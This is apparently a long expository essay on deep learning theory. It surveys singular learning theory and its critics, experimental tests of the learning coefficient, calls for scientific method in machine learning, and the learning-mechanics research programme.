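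Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters has a first-order effect on the predictions. In Murfet's formal definition, the model must be identifiable and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to changes in the parameters, must be nondegenerate everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural-network models are singular because different weights can give the same predictions. For instance, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the predictions. If two neurons have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the predictions.

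### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at parameters w exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let V(ε) be the prior probability of all the parameters with K(w) < ε. Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, as ε shrinks

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Much of the literature calls it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), its name in algebraic geometry. The multiplicity m is a whole number that matters much less than λ.

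With one parameter and K = w², w² < ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A flatter minimum therefore has a smaller λ.

When K is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their exponents add. A regular model with d parameters behaves like w₁² + … + w_d² near its solution, which gives λ = d/2. A singular model can have a much smaller λ. In the example f(x) = abx with a true function of zero, K is proportional to (ab)². In the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the points with |ab| < √ε cover an area of 4√ε·(1 + ln(1/√ε)). So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, whereas a regular model with two parameters has λ = 1.

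λ also has an interpretation in bits. Halving the permitted error multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify parameters that are good enough. Murfet prefers this to the popular picture in which λ measures how much room a valley takes up. The size of the valley affects only the constant c.

### Free energy and the size of the error

Ignoring random variation in the data, and leaving out a factor that is the same for all parameters, the marginal likelihood under a prior φ is

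Z(n) = ∫ φ(w) · e^(−nK(w)) dw

Parameters with K(w) far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, and those with K(w) below 1/n count almost fully. The integral is therefore roughly V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) if we leave out the logarithm. Its negative logarithm is λ ln n plus terms that grow more slowly. For a region of parameter space whose best solution has loss L, the same reasoning gives the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the region's weight in the posterior before rescaling:

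F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest F contains most of the posterior probability. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises every parameter equally.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.01 and λ = 5. At n = 1,000, F is 69.1 for A and 44.5 for B, so the posterior favours B by tens of billions to one. At n = 10,000, F is 92.1 for A and 146.1 for B, and the posterior favours A even more heavily. The switch from B to A happens at about n = 4,170. This is an example of a Bayesian phase transition, in which the posterior moves suddenly from one region to another as data accumulate.

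The expected loss on the next example is the increase in F when n grows by one, which is about L + λ/n. If the model can represent the truth, L is 0 and the expected Bayesian generalisation error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the learner's predictions, is about λ/n. A regular model with a million parameters has λ = 500,000, so with 50,000 examples this formula would give an error of 10 per example, which is useless. A singular model of the same size with λ = 500 would have an error of 0.01.

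The two formulas also reproduce the lag that Lotfi and colleagues found in the marginal likelihood. A predicts better than B above n = 500, where 10/n is smaller than 0.01 + 5/n, but the posterior remains concentrated on B until n is about 4,170. At n = 1,000, the Bayesian learner therefore has an expected error of 0.015, compared with 0.010 for A.

### Skalse's objections

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on the simplicity bias of networks, published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. Enthusiasts had argued that the posterior ends up at solutions with a small λ, that such solutions use fewer effective parameters and are therefore simple, and that simple solutions generalise. Skalse denied that a small λ implies a simple function. He gave a learner with 15 parameters as a counterexample:

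f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the learner's only training example, the point (1, 1). The constant function is the simplest. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, so the learner is biased towards the most complicated of the five.

The example needs a small correction. On inputs varied enough to tell the coefficients apart, a product of several parameters near zero has an exponent of 1/2, just like a single parameter. All five functions therefore have λ = 5/2, and x⁴ is favoured only through its multiplicity. The model f(x) = ax⁴ + b³ is a better example. Near f(x) = x⁴ the error behaves like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Near f(x) = 1 it behaves like a² + (b − 1)², so λ = 1. At high precision, parameters that nearly compute x⁴ take up far more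 volume than parameters that nearly compute 1, only because the constant term is written as b³ rather than b.

Skalse concluded that the theorem about generalisation error is "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The theorem guarantees good predictions relative to the learner's own prior, which is reassuring only if that prior suits the problems people have. One could also assume that networks have a simplicity bias and that a small λ usually goes with a simple function. Skalse thought both assumptions were probably true, but that the first already explains generalisation, so λ adds nothing.

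He also objected to the theory's reliance on a large number of training examples, n. Classical learning theory already shows that a learner with a finite VC dimension that fits its training data as well as possible will generalise, given enough examples, so generalisation at large n is not the puzzle.

His remaining objection is to the idea that the posterior concentrates where flat valleys cross, so that a few such points might reveal how a network can behave. That result requires an analytic loss, meaning one smooth enough to equal its own power series. It fails for the loss min(|x|, |y|), which has a sharp crease along each valley. In the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, only about 10% of the low-loss area lies within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates, however low the loss threshold. For the analytic loss x²y², the share tends to 100% as the threshold falls, but slowly. It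 is 42% at a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 69% at 10⁻¹². Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, also have creases.

Skalse agreed that treating SGD as Bayesian is a good approximation. He also expected the theory to be useful for studying phase changes in training, and perhaps double descent.

### What each side conceded

Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in the abstract. He accepted that someone can build a model in which the simpler function is harder to refine. He then separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, given that the Bayesian information criterion penalises every parameter. The second is why neural networks, among all overparameterised models, do generalise on the data people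 care about.

He thought the theory came close to solving the first problem, although someone still had to show that the large-n formulas apply in practice and that Bayesian error resembles ordinary test error. He conceded the main point on the second problem, which was that the known results about λ in particular kinds of network were far from an answer. Skalse wrote that he couldn't have described his own criticism better.

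Murfet also accepted that some expository writing had misled people, and said he had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed the theory had solved the second problem. He now thought the theory was valuable for explaining phase transitions and emergent structure instead. Liam Carroll, who wrote one of the criticised posts, defended its title, *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, as a fair way to get attention for an unknown theory. He suggested directing the criticism at the theory's proponents, himself included, because Watanabe makes no such claims about deep learning.

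Skalse also conceded that Watanabe's theorems are true and far from trivial, that the polynomial is pathological, and that a small λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real networks. He accepted that reducing the question "why is the error low?" to "why is λ low?" is real progress. (In the version of the formula closest to ordinary test error, a second quantity, the singular fluctuation, must also be low.) But he thought that studying which functions random parameters produce would lead to an answer sooner.

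Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed a different claim of Skalse's, that the theory abstracts away from the prior and from the map between parameters and functions. In a comment that someone else posted, Foré answered that the data distribution, the prior and this map together define λ, and that an error of λ/n is a satisfying result about generalisation in the Bayesian setting. He is right about the definition, but as Murfet explains elsewhere, a prior that is positive everywhere does not affect λ, so the prior matters much less than the definition suggests. The map does matter, but the theorem holds for good and bad maps alike, so using the formula to distinguish real networks from Skalse's polynomial requires calculating or measuring λ for those networks.

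Several commenters tried to supply the missing argument. One argued that a network computing a simpler function has more ways to vary its weights without changing that function. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the learner has four, the spare neuron creates flat directions that disappear when fitting the data takes all four. λ is therefore smaller for simpler data, provided that "simple" means "computable by a small network". Skalse's polynomial has no comparable structure, because its redundancy comes from how he wrote the coefficients.

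Another commenter raised a problem for Skalse's own explanation. The upper limit that algorithmic information theory puts on a function's prior probability applies to any map with a short description, including polynomial fits that generalise badly, so it does not explain why networks give a tiny probability to fewer simple functions than other learners do. This objection seems correct, and it means neither side had an answer to Murfet's second problem. Skalse's side had more direct evidence, from the random networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled.

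### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian picture but doubts that the theory's formulas describe real networks. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, an idealised spring that many systems resemble in some limit. Watanabe's formula holds for any fixed network given enough examples. In the worst case, the number required grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, so a network with millions of parameters might never be trained on enough examples for the formula to hold.

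He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the true error is w⁴ + 0.0001w² instead of w⁴. The two terms both equal 10⁻⁸ when w² = 0.0001. While the permitted error is well above 10⁻⁸, the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. It shrinks at the true rate, with λ = 1/2, only when the permitted error is below that level. Since n examples resolve errors of about 1/n, a learner would need far more than a hundred million examples to reach the theorem's value of 1/2. Almost any small imperfection in the data or architecture adds such a term. The flatness that researchers measure may therefore be real and useful without being the λ of Watanabe's theorem.

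Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the predictions fail. The first is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. A mean-field theory, which replaces the interactions between many neurons with their average effect, predicts the Bayesian free energy for this task, and experiments agree with the prediction. To first order, each neuron draws its weights independently from a fixed distribution. The free energy therefore depends on the number of neurons and on an integral over this distribution, not on the neighbourhood of any singular point. Watanabe's λ must be a rational number, but the coefficient here isn't.

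The second case is learning to write a matrix as the product of two others, a simplified form of a common method for adapting large models. The exact Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions. If some are exactly zero, the theory makes a definite prediction for large n. In the weight matrices of trained networks, however, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) for α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Many are small, but no clear gap separates them from the rest. Vaintrob set every value below a cutoff to zero, applied the theory, and found that it gave the wrong growth rate for the free energy. He acknowledges that this problem may not represent Bayesian learning in general, and he leaves out much of the mathematics, so the case deserves less confidence than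 the first.

### Does the theory concern only very large n?

The question came up again in 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a follow-up to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. A reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why overparameterised networks trained with SGD generalise. A researcher sympathetic to the theory answered that it had not. He said it shows that Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalise badly, which he thought would have saved theorists years of confusion, but it doesn't explain why networks trained with SGD do generalise.

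A critic objected that the theory takes the number of examples, n, to infinity, which is the opposite of overparameterisation and a strange setting for studying learning from limited data. A defender replied that this misdescribes the theory, which relates the average loss over all possible data to the loss on the finite sample a learner has. Watanabe's textbooks contain many examples where the effects appear at moderate n. The formula for F is an expansion whose leading terms become more accurate as n grows. Physicists and statisticians often use such expansions at finite values, and the defender thought that only experiments could show where they work.

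The critic accepted that this could work in principle but asked which terms are larger in practice. The terms missing from F = nL + λ ln n can change which solution has the lower free energy. Suppose that solution B in the earlier example has 100 directions that do not affect the loss, and that in each of them its region is half as wide as A's. This adds 100 ln 2, about 69, to B's free energy. At n = 1,000, B's free energy is then 113.9 and A's is 69.1, which reverses their ranking. Real networks have far more than 100 such directions. The critic guessed that networks usually start to generalise at values of n where the neglected terms still outweigh the leading ones. He was fairly confident of this for mildly overparameterised networks, and more so for infinitely wide ones.

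He added a case that the theory has trouble describing. Suppose learning means keeping every network whose outputs on the training data fall within a fixed tolerance of the labels. The acceptable parameters then fill whole blocks of parameter space, the volume does not shrink with the permitted error, and λ is 0 for every solution inside a block. Any differences between functions come from the sizes of the blocks, which the leading terms omit. The exchange did not settle which terms dominate in practice. Murfet had said in 2023 that this is an empirical question, and the burden of proof seems to lie with those who want to use the formula for large networks.

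### How researchers have tested it

To test the theory on a trained network, researchers need to measure λ near its weights w*. They let the weights wander around w* at random, favouring low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate of the local learning coefficient is

λ̂ = nβ · (average of L(w) − L(w*)), with β = 1/ln n

where L is the training loss and the average runs over weights near w* drawn with probability proportional to e^(−nβL(w)). In one dimension the formula recovers the known values. If L(w) = w², the average of nβw² under this distribution is exactly 1/2, and if L(w) = w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is exactly 1/4.

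In a large network the sampling is only approximate, and a trained network may not be at a minimum. Murfet reports that the estimator seems to work at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, but says that the theory "hasn't caught up yet". The critic in the 2026 exchange suspected that the estimates might not be close to the true λ. If the estimates matched λ in models where mathematicians can calculate it, such as deep linear networks (which have no nonlinearity), that would support the estimator but would not show that λ controls how well ordinary networks generalise. Vaintrob reports that, in the settings that interest him, λ̂ does not level off towards a fixed value in the way the theory predicts, which counts against the formula.

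The sharpest tests come from small models in which researchers can identify the competing solutions. Carroll used two-layer ReLU networks, in which a solution with one active neuron can have more posterior probability than one with two. Murfet and colleagues studied the toy model of superposition, a small network that has to store more features than it has hidden dimensions. Given estimates of L and λ for each solution, the free energy formula predicts which one should have the higher posterior probability at a given n, and researchers can test that prediction by sampling. Murfet said the formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly low n. This supports the formula, though in models with few parameters, where Vaintrob's objection is weakest.

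Such tests concern the posterior, but training can have a different kind of phase transition. *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations* quotes Murfet describing a dynamical phase transition as a change during a training run, typically visible as a plateau in the loss followed by a sharp drop. He knows of no agreed formal definition. A theory of where the posterior moves as n grows does not by itself predict when a training run will leave a plateau.

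Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery looked at modular addition, where some networks learn the general rule and others memorise the answers. They found that λ̂ tracked the description length of the algorithm the network had learned. This supports, at least for this task, the link between λ and simplicity that Skalse said was missing. A lower λ̂ for memorising networks would have counted against that link. Watanabe's theorems do not require the link, so neither outcome would have counted against them.

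Work on language models has been more exploratory. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper by Carroll, Jesse Hoogland, George Wang and others, tracked the local geometry of the loss during training. Carroll reports that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, emerged in distinct, interpretable stages. The method needed no prior knowledge of what the model was learning. The study tested whether λ̂ is informative, because the method would have looked useless if the stages in the geometry had not matched any change in behaviour. But the theory did not predict the number or timing of the stages, and a different number would not have contradicted it.

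Later studies by Timaeus, a research organisation built around the theory, are even harder to count as tests. Garrett Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities, which describe how a trained model's posterior responds to small changes in the training distribution. Other work by Timaeus relates such quantities to individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Vaintrob admires these results but points out that none of them depends on a singularity controlling the loss, so they would make just as much sense if Watanabe's formula failed for these networks.

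## The case for theories revised against experiments

Researchers who favour the experimental approach want theories that a measurement can contradict, and they think neural networks are unusually well suited to such theories. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers in most sciences have to use observations to infer the equations that govern a complex system. In deep learning, programmers write those equations themselves. Anyone can also repeat a training run from the same starting weights, change one setting and compare the results. A theorist who never tests a theory on real networks therefore gives up the field's main advantage.

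Networks are hard to understand even when researchers can measure everything in them. Imbue, the company where Jamie Simon works, called the machinery "completely legible" in principle when it announced the paper, but added that nobody has a unified explanation of why training works. Simon and colleagues blame complexity, since the parts of a network interact in nonlinear ways and nobody has found a simple description of real data. Experiments are also limited because researchers can inspect only samples of the data, not their source, and the largest models cost too much to train repeatedly.

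### Earlier calls for scientific method

In his 2015 post for the University of Oxford, Yarin Gal compared deep learning to making fire by rubbing sticks together. People can get a hotter fire by trying different woods and still not know why rubbing makes fire. He proposed that researchers start from a tool that works, form a hypothesis about why, derive a prediction, try to refute it, and revise the hypothesis. In physics, theory and experiment each take years of training, but in machine learning one person can complete this cycle in a day.

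Gal, a Bayesian who made one of the early calls for experimental method, also distinguished falsification from a negative result. Researchers had recently seen batch normalisation fail in certain networks, but this was only a negative result because they had no hypothesis for it to refute. As an example of a theory that could be tested, Gal gave his Bayesian explanation of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. The explanation implied that in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, the same units should stay off at every step. At least five earlier ways of applying dropout to recurrent networks had had limited success. Early tests supported the new one, and Gal asked readers to suggest experiments that might prove it wrong.

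Two years later Ali Rahimi gave an award talk at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which he compared current practice to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Simon and colleagues agree about the history but find it encouraging for theorists. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines.

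Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, asked for statistical discipline on the model of particle physics. They wanted researchers to state a hypothesis before running an experiment, and to treat the result as one draw from a distribution. To test a new activation function (the nonlinear step inside each neuron), a researcher could write the measured performance as

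performance = baseline + μ × (expected improvement)

and estimate μ. Both terms also depend on nuisance parameters, such as the data set, the optimiser and the starting weights. Suppose accuracy rises from 85.0% to 85.5%, but changing the starting weights alone moves it by a full point in either direction. Then μ = 0 fits the results about as well as μ = 1, and the experiment can't detect the improvement. Forde and Paganini thought it plausible that a significant share of published record-breaking results had this problem. They also recommended registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. In biomedicine and psychology, 61% of 127 such reports had published negative results.

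By 2026 ICLR, another leading conference, had a workshop devoted to the call, *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*. Its organisers wanted controlled experiments that could validate or falsify theories. They presented this as a complement to theorems, which they said had so far covered only overly simplified settings.

### Figuring something out and checking it

Jamie Simon has also written an essay on method, which reduces a scientist's job to figuring something out and checking it, in any order. Forde and Paganini insist that the hypothesis come first. They worry, with good reason, that when experiments are easy to run, it is easy to find patterns that aren't there. Someone who tests twenty effects that don't exist at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of "discovering" at least one. The two positions are compatible if the check uses new training runs. A researcher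 can find a pattern by exploring, which Forde and Paganini accept as an early stage of research, and then predict what it will look like in networks that nobody has trained yet.

Simon complains about papers that prove rigorous results but include no experiments. He prefers a plot with a curve calculated from theory and measured points that fall on it. Such a plot can be a harder test of a theory than a bound. On CIFAR-10, the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues for a convolutional network would have held for any test error up to 48.5%, whereas a prediction of the actual error, 32%, with a margin of one percentage point would have been wrong if the error had been 34%. The curve has to come from the theory, because a curve with as many adjustable constants as points will pass through all of them whether or not the theory is true.

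The joint paper similarly advises newcomers to try to put an experiment in every paper, keep it simple, and value a useful idea above a difficult theorem, even though conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity.

A theorist can still reach a result before experimenters do. One reader of *The paper that killed deep learning theory* had already learned from the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes that overparameterised systems can generalise if one does the full Bayesian calculation, so the random-label experiment surprised that reader less than it did many others. By Simon's standard this counts as figuring something out, but the idea still has to be tested on networks trained with SGD.

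### Five lines of evidence

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen co-authors published *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which presents five kinds of result as evidence that a theory is emerging.

One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks. The smallest of these computes abx. If the data call for a slope of s, the loss is ½(s − ab)². If a and b start equal and training takes very small steps, the learned slope u = ab changes at the rate

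du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from u₀, the learned strength of a pattern of strength s reaches half of s at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable inputs and starting weights, a larger linear network splits into independent equations of this kind and learns the strongest patterns first. This order can help generalisation if the weak patterns are mostly noise, because at time 2, for example, the network has learned the strong pattern almost completely but only about 5% of the weak one. The preference for strong patterns comes from the path that training takes, which a posterior leaves out.

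Other results come from taking the number of hidden neurons, N, to infinity. The Gaussian-process calculations described earlier divide the hidden neurons' output by √N. Training such a network changes its weights less and less as N grows, so its internal representations stay fixed in the limit. Theorists call this "lazy" training. Dividing by N instead makes the weights move further, so the network learns features even at infinite width, which is called "rich" training.

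The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Theorists had found a limit they could solve, but it lacked the feature learning of real networks, so they revised the theory by looking for another limit.

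Simple empirical laws are further evidence. The best known are scaling laws, in which test loss falls as a power of model size, data or computation. A law about sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction, shows how theory can follow measurement. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, one of the co-authors, and others trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness rose and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the step size.

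Part of the reason is simple. If the loss is ½λw², each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. The weight shrinks towards zero if the curvature λ is below 2/η, and swings ever more widely around zero if λ is above it. For η = 0.02, the threshold is 100. A real loss isn't exactly quadratic, and in 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues calculated that the growing swings push the weights towards regions of lower curvature, which reduces the sharpness. Later work predicted the path of the weights closely. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

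This is an example of the "top-down" theory that Simon and colleagues welcome alongside "bottom-up" theory, which starts from the mathematics of training. They warn that most quantities don't follow a simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right variable. Searching for the right quantity and variable can lead to discoveries, but it also gives a researcher many chances to find an accidental pattern, so testing the pattern on new runs matters most here.

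Researchers have also learned to separate the effects of training settings. If they double both the step size and the batch size and halve the number of steps, the weights usually follow nearly the same path. A theory that treats SGD as a continuous random process predicts this. Related work lets engineers tune some settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

The last line of evidence is that different networks often behave alike. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Many networks also seem to learn similar internal representations, but how similar they look depends on the measure used.

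### What would count against the programme

The paper sets seven requirements for learning mechanics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Three matter most for testing. The theory must make unambiguous quantitative statements (mathematical), experiments must confirm every major development (predictive), and theorists must state where the theory stops working (humble). Simon and colleagues expect it to break down for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks.

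That expectation is reasonable, since every branch of physics has similar limits, but it could also protect a theory from refutation, because a theorist whose prediction fails can call the network a special case. Sceptics make the same complaint about Bayesians who change the prior after seeing the result. The remedy in both cases is to commit beforehand, which here means stating which networks the theory covers.

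Simon and colleagues apply this standard to one of their own assumptions, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. Many theorists believe this hypothesis, which holds that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. If it is true, making a network finite typically worsens its performance but reduces the data, time, memory and computation it needs. Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be falsified by a demonstration that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be achieved in any other way.

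Most theorists don't name a result that would falsify their hypothesis. The one named here would be hard to obtain. It would have to show that finite width helps in general, so a single narrow network that beats a wide one wouldn't be enough. Showing that nothing else could produce the same benefit is harder still. For example, ordinary networks learn features, and can learn some tasks from far fewer examples than the lazy limit predicts. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the rich limit learns features too, so the advantage need not come from finite width.

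The hypothesis also has to specify which infinite network a finite one approximates. In very deep networks with skip connections, theorists can shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or to 1/√depth. The two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and it isn't yet clear which limit matters more. Theorists also have to increase width and the amount of data together, because if width goes to infinity while the training set stays fixed, the limit can't describe how the loss depends on model size. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise. For now it guides research, and it could become a testable claim.

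### How it relates to Bayesian theories

Simon and colleagues regard most other approaches as complementary to theirs. Citing Wilson, they agree with the statistical tradition that networks are biased towards simple functions. But they think it doesn't explain how a network and its training produce this bias, and they believe an explanation will require a close study of training. They make the same point about theories that treat learning as compression of the data.

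They describe singular learning theory researchers as pursuing the same goal, a fundamental mechanics of learning, with different tools, and hope the two groups will borrow from each other. They also mention Bayesian work that starts from the solvable infinite-width Gaussian process and then adds finite width to study how features adapt to the data.

Despite this friendliness, the two groups disagree about where the bias comes from. Valle Pérez and colleagues find most of it in untrained networks, whereas Simon and colleagues expect the explanation to depend on training. The linear network partly supports Simon and colleagues, because its preference for strong patterns appears during training and depends on how small the starting weights are. But we can't tell from a linear network how much of the bias in an image classifier arises in the same way.

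### Is the aim too low?

Lawrence Chan, who also wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, called the paper a manifesto for one research agenda in his *Quick Paper Review* (2026). He thought it argued more convincingly that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. In his view, researchers had mainly used learning mechanics to explain known facts. The exception was the method for carrying settings from small models to large ones, which he thought engineers could have found by experiment or with a simple toy model. The engineers he talked to said that such theories had not helped them with language models.

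Chan also thought the programme was less ambitious than older learning theory, which tried to explain why networks generalise. Learning mechanics describes averages over many weights and examples, and doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. Even if it succeeded completely, it would therefore fall short of the scientific theory of deep learning promised in the title.

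The paper anticipates some of this. It predicts that a full account of large language models will take considerable time, but argues that "local theories" of parts of the system are already useful. It compares learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. It answers critics who say that decades of theory have produced little by arguing that deep learning's practical success is recent and that established sciences also took decades. Chan accepted this reply.

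Whether the ambition is lower depends on the standard. Researchers in learning mechanics give up guarantees that hold for every data set, but they try to predict actual numbers, which a loose bound doesn't do. Chan has a point about generalisation, though. The paper lists as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity among functions with low loss, and if so, which one. That is close to the question of why networks generalise, and the authors have no general answer yet, since good predictions about sharpness or step size don't provide one.

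Dmitry Vaintrob defended theory with a thought experiment in the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. Suppose people feared that the Sun would destroy the Earth, and had only the physics known before the Second World War. They would have idealised models of glowing bodies, a solution for the hydrogen atom, limits such as Newtonian mechanics, and crude instruments. None of these would explain the Sun, but further work of this kind led to the standard model of particle physics. Vaintrob thinks that infinite-width limits and toy tasks such as modular addition could play a similar part in deep learning. He thought Chan lumped very different kinds of theory together, but didn't accuse him of rejecting theory because it explains little so far.

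Chan answered that physicists of the 1930s already knew a great deal about the Sun. They knew its composition from its spectrum, and they had a good idea of its energy source because four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus. They also knew how the mass and brightness of stars are related, what remnants a star might leave, and roughly how long stars last. In his view, deep learning theory now has scaling laws, which correspond to the relations between stars, and infinite-width limits, which roughly correspond to the remnants. But it has only rudimentary ideas about the mechanisms by which SGD produces capable systems, which correspond to the Sun's composition and energy source.

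He thought Lord Kelvin was a better parallel for the older learning theory. Kelvin calculated that the Sun and Earth were about 20 million years old, but biologists thought evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. More work with the same physics could not have corrected him, because he knew nothing of radioactivity, quantum mechanics or relativity. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections. Chan said he wanted much more investment in theory, but not in the classical kind.

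Physics offers precedents for both men's positions, so we have to judge from current theories' results, rather than from the analogy, whether they need patience or replacement. Vaintrob pointed out that mean-field theory, the theory of the rich limit, reproduces the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition, while the theory of the lazy limit does not. This is the kind of evidence Chan had asked for, and he later came to view mean-field theory more favourably. Vaintrob's more general claim, that mean-field theory explains how networks generalise on any task that a small circuit can perform, rested on unpublished work and covered only Bayesian learning.

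### Is the missing piece a theory of data?

A commenter on Chan's review drew a different lesson from the lack of applications. The commenter found deep learning theory fairly impressive, and took its failure to explain much about the largest language models as a hint that the important complexity lies in the data. The commenter compared the theory to the physics of single neurons. Each firing neuron in a brain must on average set off about one other, since otherwise activity dies out or turns into a seizure. This is true and useful, but it doesn't explain what the brain computes.

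The commenter argued mainly from the no-free-lunch theorem. If a language model generalises from its original training to a new task, the two must share some structure. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody can yet derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

Chan gave three replies. First, learning theory was also mathematically sophisticated in 2016, and the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation must refer to the data or to the particular function being learned. Second, the useful insights hadn't needed heavy mathematics. In his view, toy models of superposition had led to more practical tools than all of deep learning theory. Third, if theories of learning had proved useless in practice, he saw no reason to expect a theory of data to do better. He added that the no-free-lunch theorem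 also applies to the learner, since a rock doesn't generalise from any amount of data.

Chan is right that the theorem doesn't favour either side. Simon and colleagues say the field needs both theories and include a theory of data in their own programme. The linear network shows why. Its equation predicts which pattern the network learns first, but the strengths 4 and 1 come from the data. For photographs or text, someone has to find out which statistics replace those numbers.

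### Do experiments need a prior?

A philosophical objection to the whole experimental approach is that experiments can't choose between theories unless scientists already have some idea of which theories are plausible. Suppose that in one theory sharpness settles near 2/η in every network trained this way, and in another it settles near 2/η in every network trained so far but near 3/η in all later ones. Every past measurement fits both equally well. Scientists dismiss the second because it seems arbitrary, a judgement they make before seeing the results.

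The physics blog 4gravitons describes the same difficulty in particle physics. The most popular general framework for departures from the Standard Model still assumes that the forces keep their known symmetries, and dropping such assumptions soon leaves physicists with an unmanageable number of parameters. The blogger concludes that scientists have to use judgement about which models to compare and what counts as an extra parameter.

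Bayes' rule shows the role of this judgement. It applies to theories as it does to functions. If two theories give the results the same probability, the scientist's prior odds between them don't change. Otherwise the odds shift towards the theory that made the results more probable, by the ratio of the two probabilities.

This is a good argument for Bayesian reasoning by scientists, but it doesn't support Bayesian theories of networks. The prior here describes how plausible a scientist finds each theory, whereas the prior in a Bayesian theory of generalisation describes how often random weights compute each function. Bayes' rule can even lead a scientist to doubt a Bayesian theory of training. For example, a scientist who starts with odds of 4 to 1 that SGD samples from the posterior, and then obtains results that are ten times as probable if it doesn't, should change the odds to 5 to 2 against.

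Conversely, a researcher could use confidence intervals, as Forde and Paganini recommend, and still find that SGD closely resembles posterior sampling, even though confidence intervals don't assign probabilities to theories. That researcher would also need judgement to decide which nuisance parameters to include and how far each might vary.

The objection does limit what a good fit can prove. Measurements that match a theory's curve support it only against rivals that predict a different curve. For example, Wilson explains double descent by effective dimensionality, while Simon and colleagues count it among the phenomena that linearised networks capture. Another plot of double descent would therefore do little to help decide between a Bayesian account of generalisation and one based on training.

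## Does training by gradient descent behave like Bayesian sampling?

Researchers have tested whether SGD's probability of reaching a function roughly matches that function's posterior probability. They have counted the functions that repeated training runs produce and studied networks drawn from the posterior.

### Two probabilities for the same function

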